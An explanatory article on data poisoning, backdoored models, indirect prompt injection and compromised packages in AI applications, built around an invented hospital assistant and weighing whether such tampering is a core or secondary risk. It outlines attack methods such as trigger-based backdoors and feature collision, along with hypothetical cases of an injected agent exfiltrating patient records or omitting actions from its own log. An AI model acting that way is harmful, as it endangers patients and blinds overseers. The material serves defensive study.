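# Malicious data injection and compromised supply chains in AI applications

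## How data reaches an AI application and where it can be tampered with

A company that offers an AI application, such as a chatbot or a search assistant, usually takes a model that another company trained on text written by millions of strangers, and runs it with software that volunteers maintain. While the application runs, it also takes in outside material such as web pages, emails and uploaded files. The AI data supply chain is everyone and everything that supplies, stores, processes or passes on the data, models and software used to build and run such an application. Malicious data injection means placing content chosen by an attacker where an AI system will learn from it or read it. This lets the attacker change what the application does without breaking into it.

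Researchers studied such attacks long before chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers also attacked spam filters early on, by composing spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. Both attacks made the whole system worse, which its operator could notice. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described an attack that was harder to notice and treated it as a supply-chain problem. Training a large image classifier took weeks on many processors, so users sent the job to a cloud provider or downloaded a model that someone else had trained.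 Either supplier could deliver a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger in the input, such as a particular word, string or circumstance. In the paper's road-sign experiments, the trigger could be as simple as a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, and accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%.

### From web crawl to answer

Take an invented example. A hospital sets up an assistant that answers staff questions about drugs, procedures and appointments.

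The model behind an AI application starts with pretraining, the first and largest training stage, mostly on text from the public web. There is too much of this text to read carefully. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data. In most cases, they write, no single entity controls all of it. A published dataset is often just a list of labels and links to content on other people's servers. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, explains that who could change the content depends on how it is collected. If the dataset is a curated list of links, anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what its links deliver. If it is a periodic snapshot of a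 site such as Wikipedia, an editor can alter a page shortly before the snapshot is taken. A raw web crawl takes in whatever site owners publish, with no trusted curator to spot malicious edits.

Data poisoning is injection into data used for training, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Suppose someone fills a group of patient-advice pages with the false claim that two drugs are safe to take together. The crawler collects the pages, and years later the hospital's assistant repeats the claim. The attack works because of what training does. In the standard form that Gu and colleagues give, the procedure looks for the parameters Θ that make the sum

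Σ L(F(xᵢ), zᵢ)

as small as possible, where xᵢ is a training input, zᵢ its supposedly correct answer, F the model and L a measure of how far the model's output lies from that answer. For a language model in pretraining, the "correct answer" is simply the next token of the text. Every example adds one term to the sum, and no part of the formula records who wrote the example or why.

The next step is post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent through fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning. The developer chooses this data far more deliberately than pretraining data, but does not write all of it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may collect examples and ratings from large numbers of people. The hospital may then fine-tune the model further on questions and answers from its pharmacists and on a medical dataset that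 it bought. A paid annotator, the dataset's seller or an employee with write access could each insert malicious data. Any user could do the same if the hospital trains the model on staff ratings of its answers. The NSA guidance therefore calls for holding user feedback to the same security standards as training data.

Before fine-tuning the model, the hospital downloads it as a file of parameters from a public repository. The uploader controls what the file contains. An attacker could take over the uploader's account and replace the file, or publish an altered copy under a similar name. Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained pretrained models in 2017 and found that the usual methods often allowed an attacker to substitute a backdoored one. The hospital would want provenance, a verifiable record of where a model or dataset came from and what was done to it. A digital signature supplies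 part of that record, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that the publisher added before signing.

A backdoored version of the assistant might answer ordinary questions correctly and recommend a dangerous dose whenever the question mentions one manufacturer's product. The mention of the product is the trigger. Gu and colleagues state the attacker's task as two conditions. The buyer tests the model on held-back examples and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some threshold a*, so the attacker needs

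accuracy of the backdoored model on the buyer's test ≥ a*.

A backdoored model must give a different answer from the honest model's on every input that carries the trigger. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses that answer. This requirement hardly conflicts with the need to do well on the buyer's test set, which is unlikely to contain a trigger the buyer doesn't know about. An attacker can meet both requirements by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples, labels them with the desired answer, and leaves the rest unchanged. Training then finds parameters that fit both the altered and the unaltered examples.

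Researchers report the attack success rate for such an attack, which is the share of triggered tests in which the attacker's behaviour appears. This rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because an attack that succeeds in 10% of single tries succeeds at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time.

To run the model, the hospital also installs software packages, which load the parameters, extract text from PDFs and handle network requests. Companies and volunteers maintain these packages, and installing one usually installs others it depends on. A package is compromised when somebody puts malicious code into it, and that code runs on the machine of whoever installs or uses the package. A maintainer can add such code, as can anyone who takes over the maintainer's account. An attacker can also publish a malicious package whose name differs by one letter from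 a popular one, which people may install by mistyping. A compromised update to the hospital's PDF reader, for example, might copy database passwords to an outside server. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) cites a 2024 case in which users of a published AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware along with it.

Once running, the assistant still has no information about the hospital's current procedures, so it relies on retrieval, which fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model as context. The document store holds internal guidelines, manufacturers' leaflets, suppliers' notices and referral letters. The hospital controls the store, but outsiders wrote much of its content and so had a chance to influence what the model reads. This makes the assistant vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content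 that a model reads while running. A supplier's leaflet might contain text, invisible on the printed page, that directs the assistant to recommend the supplier's product and leave out its rivals. The model receives the hospital's instructions, the question and the leaflet as one continuous text, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command.

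A planted document does not need to contain an instruction. A leaflet with a false dosage may be enough if the document store returns it for a relevant question. Vassilev and colleagues list this under indirect prompt injection and call it knowledge base poisoning, which is an awkward name because the attack does not alter the training data.

Tools are the last way data reaches the application. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. The software around it prompts the model, carries out the tool call that the model's output specifies, puts the result into the next prompt, and repeats. If the hospital's assistant can search the web, look up appointments and message the wards, then every search result and every reply from an outside service adds text to the prompt, and the people who run those services can change that text. An attack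 can also do more harm than it could in a plain question-answering system, because an instruction hidden in a web page could lead the assistant to send a patient's record to an outside address. This kind of indirect injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get around the model's restrictions. Here the nurse who asked the question did nothing wrong and may never see the page.

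### Learned behaviour, reading matter and running code

These attacks affect different parts of an application. Poisoned training data and backdoored downloads change the model's parameters, which store what it has learned. Every copy of the model file contains the change, and cleaning up the original web pages does not repair a model already trained on them. An injected document changes only what the model reads. Once the hospital deletes the leaflet, it no longer affects later answers, unless the assistant has saved something from it or already acted on it. Malicious code in a package can do harm without changing the model or what it reads. The code runs with whatever permissions the application has, and the assistant's answers may remain correct.

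The Australian Cyber Security Centre distinguishes a poisoned model from a model file packed with malicious code, which runs when the user loads the file, but a single download can contain both. Removing the code leaves any backdoor in the model's parameters, and a file format that cannot carry executable code does not protect against bad parameters. The agency also describes a form of code tampering in which attackers scatter pieces of malware through the parameters, where antivirus software may not scan, to be reassembled on the victim's machine.

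An attacker can also use one web page for two attacks. A crawler may collect the page for a training set, and the hospital's assistant may fetch it in a search the same afternoon. The route matters more to a defender than the page, because a filter on training data doesn't check what the assistant fetches later. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between data poisoning in training and prompt injection in deployed systems in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They warn that a defence that works at one stage may be irrelevant at another.

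### Tampering, honest error and drift

Much of the bad data in a hospital's system will come from mistakes, not attacks. A pharmacist may upload last year's guideline, or the purchased dataset may contain duplicates or incorrect labels. The Australian guidance lists low-quality data among its supply-chain risks but describes it as "not an intentional attack" and treats poisoning separately.

Data drift also causes trouble. The NSA guidance defines it as change in the statistical properties of a running system's input, which over time makes the input differ from the model's training data. One of its examples is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. At the hospital, a laboratory might start reporting results in new units, or a new drug might come on the market after training ended. The guidance describes the resulting loss of accuracy as natural and expected, and adds that healthcare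 operators need to catch it before it affects patients.

The agencies suggest using the pace of change to tell drift from attack. A slow decline points to drift, and an abrupt, dramatic change points to an attempt to compromise the model. This is a reasonable first guess, but not much more. It suits poisoning that degrades a model across the board, which ordinary accuracy monitoring usually catches anyway. A backdoored model shows no decline until the trigger arrives. Non-malicious changes can also be sudden. The switch from miles to kilometres, for example, would happen overnight.

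Retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, can give an attacker a chance to corrupt the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these systems on new sensor readings as the plant's behaviour shifts. An attacker who imitates corrupted sensor signals during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that it later mistakes a real attack for normal operation.

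A wrong dose is equally dangerous to the patient whether it came from sabotage, a typing mistake or a change of units, but the cause matters when deciding which checks to trust. A routine review has a fair chance of finding an outdated guideline that a pharmacist left in place, because nobody tried to hide it. An attacker can put false data where the review is likely to miss it. A check that has caught accidental errors for years may therefore do badly against deliberate ones.

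### Trustworthiness

The property at stake in all this is trustworthiness: justified confidence that a system is what its users need it to be. The standard list of what that involves comes from NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the institute's AI Risk Management Framework, a first version that NIST has since begun to revise. Trustworthy AI systems, on this list, are:

- valid and reliable
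- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Malicious data injection is primarily a security problem, but it can damage most of an AI application's other properties. The false claim about two drugs makes the hospital's assistant less valid and less safe. The hidden instruction that sends out a patient's record breaches privacy. If the hospital cannot trace a bad answer to its source among several trillion tokens, it will struggle to explain the answer or hold anyone accountable for it. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised to withstand attack may lose accuracy and fairness, and that organisations may have to decide which properties to prioritise for a given use.

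## The case for treating compromised data as a core security risk

An organisation that has to choose between accuracy, fairness and resistance to attack needs evidence about each, and it gets most of that evidence from tests. People who call compromised data a core risk start from a worry about those tests. Someone who tampers with the data behind an AI application can make it misbehave and still pass them. They conclude that an organisation should establish that its data is sound before relying on anything else it believes about the application. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs as follows:

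1. Data determines what an AI application does, much as source code determines what ordinary software does.
2. Nobody can read a model's parameters and see everything it has learned.
3. One tampered source can reach every application built on it.
4. Removing what a model learned from tampered data may require training it again.
5. Tests of accuracy, safety and fairness assume that nobody has tampered with the data. Where that assumption fails, their results lose force.

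If all this is true, an organisation cannot trust its other evidence about an AI application until it has reason to trust the data, and compromised data belongs among its core risks.

### The premises

Much of the argument depends on comparing data with code. The NSA and its partner agencies reason that anyone able to tamper with a model's training data can change how the model reaches its decisions, because it learned to make them from that data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019. It states that data "is becoming a new coding mechanism" and gives the example of spam filters, which programmers used to write by hand and which now learn from samples of spam.

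The comparison between training data and code is imperfect because a line of code has an exact effect, while a single training example shifts a model's parameters slightly, by an amount that depends on all the other examples. A poisoned example is usually weaker than a malicious line of code, but it is also harder for a reviewer to judge. Experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor suggest that the number of examples an attacker needs can be small.

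The claim that nobody can interpret a model's parameters is also empirical and could become false. With ordinary software, the hospital's IT staff can compare two versions of the source code and ask what each changed line is for. Further training changes numbers throughout a model file, and staff cannot list what the model has learned by inspecting the new numbers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre, expects methods for explaining models to become a key security tool as they mature. A reliable method would make the argument much weaker.

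Tampering spreads because developers build on each other's work. The NSA guidance warns that bad data can compromise both the models trained on it and any later models built on those. A medical software company might adapt a poisoned base model and sell the result to a hundred hospitals, none of which ever saw the original data. Ordinary software packages spread tampering in the same way, but a poisoned model is harder to repair. A hospital can replace a bad package with a corrected one, whereas each company that adapted the bad model has its own altered copy and must redo its work on a clean base. Only experiments can show whether the bad behaviour survives adaptation.

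The premise about retraining includes the word "may" because the remedy depends partly on when the tampered data entered. If it entered when the hospital fine-tuned the model on its pharmacists' answers, the hospital can correct the answers and repeat that step fairly cheaply. Only the developer has the data and computers to repeat the pretraining. Developers can also try cheaper remedies, such as further training on clean examples or pruning, which removes parts of the model. Reese and colleagues report that these can reduce the threat but cannot guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

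The premise about tests is closest to pure logic, and a little probability makes it precise. Let p be the hospital's estimate, before testing, of the chance that its model contains a backdoor. Let b be the chance that a backdoored model passes the test, and c the chance that a clean one does. By Bayes' rule, once the model has passed,

P(backdoor | pass) = pb / (pb + (1 − p)c).

Gu and colleagues' attacker designs the backdoored model to meet the buyer's accuracy threshold, so b is roughly equal to c. The formula then reduces to p, and the hospital learns nothing from the test about whether the model has a backdoor. If p is 1%, the estimate stays at 1% after the model passes an ordinary accuracy test, however many questions the test contains. A pass lowers the estimate only if backdoored models fail the test more often than clean ones. If a test halved b and left c unchanged, a pass would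 lower the estimate to about 0.5%.

The argument's weakest point is its dependence on p, whose value cannot be determined by logic alone. If p is one in a million, the hospital loses almost nothing by trusting its test results. Reese and colleagues concede that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They respond by predicting that incentives for attackers will grow as AI spreads into critical systems.

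All five premises apply to poisoned training data and backdoored downloads. The premises about unreadable parameters and retraining do not apply to a planted leaflet, which staff can read and delete. The premise about tests still applies, because a test does not cover documents that arrive after it is run. Malicious code in a package can also evade tests, but a programmer can in principle read it.

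### How injection defeats each trustworthiness characteristic

Suppose the hospital tests its assistant against every characteristic on NIST's list and the assistant passes. The hospital has taken no measures against malicious data injection.

The hospital sets aside a tenth of the medical dataset it bought to test whether the assistant is valid and reliable. One of the seller's employees has changed the dose of a blood thinner throughout the dataset. The false dose is in both the training and test questions, so the assistant repeats it and the test marks it correct. The Australian Signals Directorate added a warning to its guidance in March 2026 that a comparison with reference data is invalid if someone has poisoned the reference data too.

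A backdoor makes an assistant omit allergy warnings only when a question contains a certain kind of product code. In a safety test with several hundred cases that require an allergy warning, the assistant gives every warning because none of the cases contains such a code. A nurse who later copies a code from a package into her question gets the dose without the warning.

A system should keep attackers out and recover if one gets in. Compromised data can undermine both. If a hospital notices strange answers from its AI model and restores last month's backup, the backup may contain the same model file and therefore the same backdoor. The hospital's other defences may also have backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe an AI intrusion detector trained on poisoned data, which an attacker could reliably get past by hiding a trigger in network traffic.

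Accountability and transparency depend on records. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on AI coding assistants in which instructions hidden in a shared configuration file can include an order not to log the malicious actions. If the hospital's assistant wrote its own activity log, a similar instruction in a supplier's notice could lead it to cancel a patient's appointment and leave the cancellation out of the log. The log would look complete but would not explain why the appointment was missing.

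During testing, the hospital's reviewers found the assistant's explanations clear and took this as evidence that it was explainable and interpretable. A backdoor now makes the assistant prefer one company's inhaler. When asked why, it gives a sensible list of clinical reasons, none of which determined the choice. This mismatch may sometimes be detectable. Reese and colleagues review a defence that looks for answers the model's stated reasoning does not support, on the theory that a backdoor leads straight from trigger to answer. An attacker could make the mismatch harder to find by also writing plausible reasoning into the poisoned examples.

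Some of the pharmacists' questions used in fine-tuning contained patients' details. In the privacy test, staff ask the assistant for those details in several ways, and it refuses each time. But a contractor who helped prepare the data has planted a backdoor that makes the model reveal these details when a user types a certain phrase. The contractor can retrieve them through the ordinary chat window without having to get past the access controls on the patient database.

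Poisoned data can make a system unfair to one group while barely changing its average accuracy. Suppose an AI assistant suggests how urgent each appointment is, and 2% of its cases are referrals from one clinic. If poisoned examples cut its accuracy on those referrals from 95% to 45%, its overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 94%. An audit that compares accuracy by sex and age may miss the problem, because its designers had no reason to compare clinics.

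These cases show that an application can pass a sensible test of each characteristic and still fail on that characteristic. They don't show how often this happens, and an attacker would need access, skill and a motive each time. Some of the failures could also happen without an attacker, which makes it harder to attribute a failure to sabotage. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn "natural trojans", shortcuts such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, which someone might later exploit. They also found that some of their methods for detecting hidden behaviour can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws, which gives the hospital a further reason to look for it.

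### The position of official guidance

The NSA guidance of May 2025, issued with agencies including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, comes close to treating compromised data as a core security risk. It calls data security "paramount" in developing and deploying AI and names three main areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. It lists the data supply chain as a risk at all six stages of an AI system's life, from planning to monitoring, maliciously modified data at every stage after planning, and drift only once the system is in use. It also warns users of web-scale datasets not to assume that the data is clean.

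This is strong language, but the agencies were writing about data security and did not rank it against other dangers, such as stolen passwords. They include drift, which needs no attacker, so their concern is the soundness of data in general. They add that AI data security depends on ordinary cybersecurity for every dataset involved, which also fits the view that existing practice covers most of the problem.

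The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) concludes that without proper safeguards, "poisoned data, backdoors and malicious code" can compromise AI systems and lead to further exploitation. The agency first issued the guidance alone, in October 2025. The March 2026 revision involved agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the change log for *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Agencies from eight countries now support the guidance, which shows that the concern is shared beyond Australia.

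The two versions differ on how common the problem is. In October the agency cited research that found around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. In March it changed this to "several organisations" and replaced percentages about data leaks and breaches with similarly vague wording. It gave no reason in the change log. The 25% figure therefore deserves little weight, though the advice does not depend on it. The agency treats the subject as part of an organisation's "broader cyber security risk management strategy", which is a more modest position than putting data first.

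Reese and colleagues use the most forceful language of the three, calling standard AI supply chains "a major vulnerability" because developers rely on public datasets and other people's models, which no single organisation can practically vet in full. In their conclusions, they list many places where an attacker could insert a backdoor, including web-scale datasets, companies that host models for others, and the developer's own premises. To support the concern about hosting companies, they cite work by the security firm Wiz, whose researchers found weaknesses at SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to customers' private AI files.

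TrojAI's teams also ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Reese and colleagues describe most publicly disclosed cases as academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, but see them as early signs of a more persistent threat. They have good evidence of what attackers could do but much less of what attackers are doing, and a programme set up to study backdoors has some reason to stress the importance of backdoors.

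### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

EU law addresses part of this concern. Under the AI Act (official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page), providers must design high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance.

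Paragraph 5 lists the AI-specific attacks that a provider's technical measures must address "where appropriate". These include data poisoning, which is manipulation of the training dataset, and model poisoning, which the Act defines as manipulation of pretrained components used in training. A backdoored base model would count as model poisoning. The measures must aim to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks, so a provider that only screens its data before training would have trouble showing that it had done enough.

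The paragraph covers inputs designed to cause a model to "make a mistake", and a hidden instruction in a leaflet could plausibly count as one, though the paragraph does not mention indirect prompt injection by name. Paragraph 4 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation, as could happen if the hospital retrained its assistant on its own past answers.

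Article 15 of the EU AI Act supports the core-risk view only in part. It makes protection against poisoning a condition of lawful sale for high-risk systems and puts it in the same article as accuracy and robustness. But it does not rank poisoning above the other attacks it lists, and it requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider could argue that a particular threat is too remote to justify an expensive defence.

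The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation signed on 8 July that amends the Act, moved the dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because their use appears in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they fall under the EU product laws in Annex I

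Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, attribute the delay to late technical standards, late appointment of national authorities and the resulting costs. EU lawmakers did not say the risks were smaller than they had thought.

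The date for the hospital would depend on what its assistant is for. A version that recommends doses to individual patients might qualify as a medical device and so fall under Annex I, while one that only finds documents and books appointments might not be high-risk. Under the Omnibus, functions intended solely to assist users or make a service more efficient do not count as safety functions.

### What changes when a risk is core

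The label "core" matters only if it changes what the hospital does. Suppose a month before launch, the hospital learns that an intruder had access to its dataset seller's account for two weeks. The assistant has passed every test, and nobody has found an altered record. If the hospital treats compromised data as a secondary risk, it might note the event, ask the seller for reassurance and launch on time. If it treats the risk as core, it delays the launch until it has obtained a version of the dataset from before the intrusion and fine-tuned the model again.

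The hospital has to budget for the second course before anything goes wrong. It needs an isolated system for examining incoming data, clean copies of earlier datasets and models, and the means to retrain. The Australian Signals Directorate lets each organisation prioritise measures according to its own risk assessment. It notes that training several models on different data and comparing their outputs may be impractical in lower-risk situations. A hospital that has classed the risk as low will therefore not pay for that comparison, even if it follows the guidance faithfully.

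Testing also has to change, because a good score no longer shows that the assistant is ready. The hospital has to show where the test questions came from and keep them away from the people who supply the training data. The NSA guidance calls for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. Developers should also keep training data in a signed database. If the database fails its certificate check, they should abort the training run and audit the whole database, according to the version of the guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, or a certification body test models before they go into critical systems. All of these steps cause delay, which a hospital would have little reason to accept if it regarded poisoning as a minor matter.

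The hardest question in the example may be who has the authority to postpone the launch. The pharmacists check medical content and the IT department looks after servers, so responding to a break-in at the dataset seller may seem to be nobody's job. The 2025 Australian guidance warns that working with outside suppliers can create security gaps by leaving responsibilities unclear. The 2026 revision asks organisations to make suppliers report incidents, to require an AI bill of materials (a list of what went into a system) and to prepare an incident plan for the AI supply chain. A hospital that took this seriously would give one person charge of the plan and the authority to stop a release.

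The NSA guidance also advises buyers to consider requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their systems are free of known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this assurance, because a supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign the certificate. A hospital that relies on it would also want to know what checks the supplier carried out.

All of this takes money and staff from other work. The hospital may have to delay better phishing protection, and nurses will wait longer for a tool that could prevent ordinary mistakes. If the hospital calls every risk core, the word will indeed be only a label. The argument from the five premises shows that compromised data can undermine other safeguards, but the hospital still has to decide whether this is likely enough to take priority over more familiar threats.

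## The case for treating it as a secondary risk

Sceptics accept that poisoning works in experiments and that a hospital with a poisoned model would be in trouble, but they say the chance that someone has tampered with a given model usually isn't large enough to worry about. They give four reasons. Published attacks often rely on more access than an outsider would have. Many of these attacks fail when the test conditions change. Few organisations report having suffered one. A criminal can usually do the same harm faster with a stolen password or an unpatched server. On this view, the hospital should spend its security budget on passwords and patches first, and return to poisoned data if the evidence changes.

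The main studies behind this view predate 2025. Most of the researchers who conducted them work on attacks against machine learning, and they criticised their own field to improve it, not out of scepticism.

### Assumed and actual access

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning and called for more realistic threat models. They ask researchers to limit what the attacker knows about the target and how much training data the attacker can alter, and to test attacks on real applications whose defenders respond. They also defend assuming that an attacker knows everything about a system when the purpose is to test a defence against the worst case. That worst case is a poor guide to everyday risk. In a shorter article, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*,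 Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example of an unrealistic assumption, an attack that requires control of the entire training set.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares such assumptions with practice, using an anonymous survey of 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data. Of these, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that the data was publicly accessible. To plant a backdoor through the training data and then use it, an outsider also needs to send inputs to the finished model. Only 4.7% of respondents reported that third parties had both kinds of access.

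Grosse and colleagues then compared these answers with published attacks. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 let the attacker alter 10–30% of the training data, and the other three allowed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed 10–30%. The researchers used the share of data from public sources as a measure of what an outsider could alter, and estimated that fewer than 11% of respondents fell in the 10–30% range. Most took either very little or a great deal of their data from public sources.

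These figures support the sceptics less firmly than they first appear to. Among respondents who kept their final dataset closed, about 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources, where an outsider could have altered it before collection. Almost half of all respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and guarding its own data does not protect a company from a backdoor in such a model. The argument also weakens as attacks require less of the training data. The researchers estimate that an attack needing only 5% of it could affect about 40% of the respondents' projects.

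### Success that depends on the test

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested whether published attacks still work after ordinary changes in how the victim trains a model. They recreated four attacks on image classifiers under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. Each test consisted of 100 trials, each with one randomly chosen target image. Before any changes, the attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials.

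The most successful was feature collision, and its design explains why such results can be fragile. Suppose the attacker wants a model to label one particular photo of an aeroplane, t, as a frog. The attacker takes a photo of a frog, b, and searches for an image x that makes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

as small as possible. Here f is the part of the network that turns an image into the list of numbers used to classify it. The first term makes x resemble the aeroplane to the network, while the second, weighted by β, keeps it looking like a frog to a person. The image x enters the training set with the label "frog", which a human reviewer would accept. Training teaches the model to call x a frog, and because the aeroplane photo has nearly the same numbers, the model calls that a frog too.

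The attack depends on both f and t. If the victim uses a different network, f changes, and x and t may no longer be close together. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the poisoned images on networks of a different design from the attacker's, feature collision and two of the other attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. When they mirrored the target photo, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time. Data augmentation, the routine practice of training on flipped and cropped copies of each image, cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 51% and that of another attack, convex polytope, from 88% to 19%.

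The researchers also built a benchmark to compare six attacks under the same rules. In one test, the victim fine-tuned a model on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The strongest attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the victim's network and 8.5% otherwise. In another test, the victim trained a model from scratch, and five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sixth reached 26%. On a different dataset, two attacks reached 32% and 44%.

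Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the methods pose no practical threat but that some recent ones justify concern. Both findings matter to the hospital, because a criminal with one target would probably not attempt an attack with an 8.5% chance of success, but someone who can poison a dataset used by a hundred companies may need to succeed only once.

### Cheaper ways in

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, mostly in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare and banking. At each, they sought out the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. One security analyst named "spearphishing and malware" as the top threat (spearphishing is fraud by messages tailored to the recipient). The analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".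 Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

Yet when the researchers asked which attack on machine learning would affect their organisation most, ten respondents chose poisoning, the most common answer. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, although four chose a backdoored model, which often arrives through that supply chain. These answers are compatible with the sceptical view because risk depends on both harm and likelihood. An organisation can fear poisoning more than any other attack on its models and still think a fraudulent email is more likely.

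Attackers weigh up costs too. A rational attacker prefers the method with the highest value of

qV − C,

where q is the chance of success, V the value of succeeding and C the cost of trying. Take a criminal who wants the hospital's patient records. With phishing, the criminal can write to every member of staff and find out within days whether anyone gave up a password. With poisoning, the criminal has to guess which data the hospital will use, get altered records into it, hope that training produces the backdoor, and then gain access to the assistant in order to use it. If each of these four steps independently had an even chance of working, the whole plan would succeed about 6% of the time.

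This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because the studies do not compare what different attacks cost criminals. It rests mainly on reasoning and practitioners' remarks. The argument also depends on what the attacker wants. For example, stealing one nurse's password would not help a company that wants thousands of assistants to recommend its inhaler. A stolen password can also be the first step in poisoning if it belongs to someone who publishes a dataset. The argument hardly applies to indirect prompt injection, since hiding an instruction in a web page may cost no more than sending a phishing email.

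### Rarely attempted, rarely successful or rarely noticed

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), 24 of the 139 practitioners surveyed (17.3%) reported that someone had got around one of their AI systems or workflows. Only five described an attack on the machine learning itself, and two of those attacks were poisoning. Four described ordinary attacks, such as cryptocurrency-mining malware, six described data breaches, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

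In the better-described poisoning case, which required no mathematics, a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled the work or sabotaged it. Respondents who thought poisoning irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders could not reach their data, but keeping outsiders out would not have helped in this case. Others doubted that anyone would be motivated to try.

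A low count of incidents has three possible explanations, which sceptics sometimes run together. Leaving aside failed attempts,

reported attacks = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that someone notices and reports.

Two reported attacks could mean that attackers made four attempts, two succeeded and the victims noticed both. They could also mean that attackers made 1,000 attempts, 20 succeeded and the victims noticed only two, which would leave 18 organisations running poisoned systems without knowing it. The first case would justify giving the risk a low priority, while the second would justify spending more on detection.

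The evidence that attackers rarely attempt such attacks is largely opinion. About half of the respondents in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues thought an attack on their AI systems was unlikely in the following year. More recently, experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, consistently reported that states were targeting American AI capabilities. That suggests motivated attackers, but these states may want to steal models rather than poison them.

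There is better evidence that attacks rarely succeed, at least for carefully optimised attacks on image classifiers whose design the attacker doesn't know. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how often these attacks succeed, but their results are much less informative about simple backdoors in language models.

Attacks may be succeeding unnoticed, and this possibility is the hardest to rule out. In the 2020 interviews by Kumar and colleagues, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning, and security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on it. In a 2023 questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers were spread evenly around 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to analyse.

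Even a visible fault can be hard to trace to its cause. One practitioner in the 2022 survey described a malware detector that got worse after one family of malware came to dominate its training data. This looked like poisoning, but the practitioner blamed a badly configured filter.

Public records will also seldom include backdoors. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) drew on 1,130 entries in the public AI Incident Database, which relies on journalists, users and researchers to submit cases, and they can submit only what they have seen.

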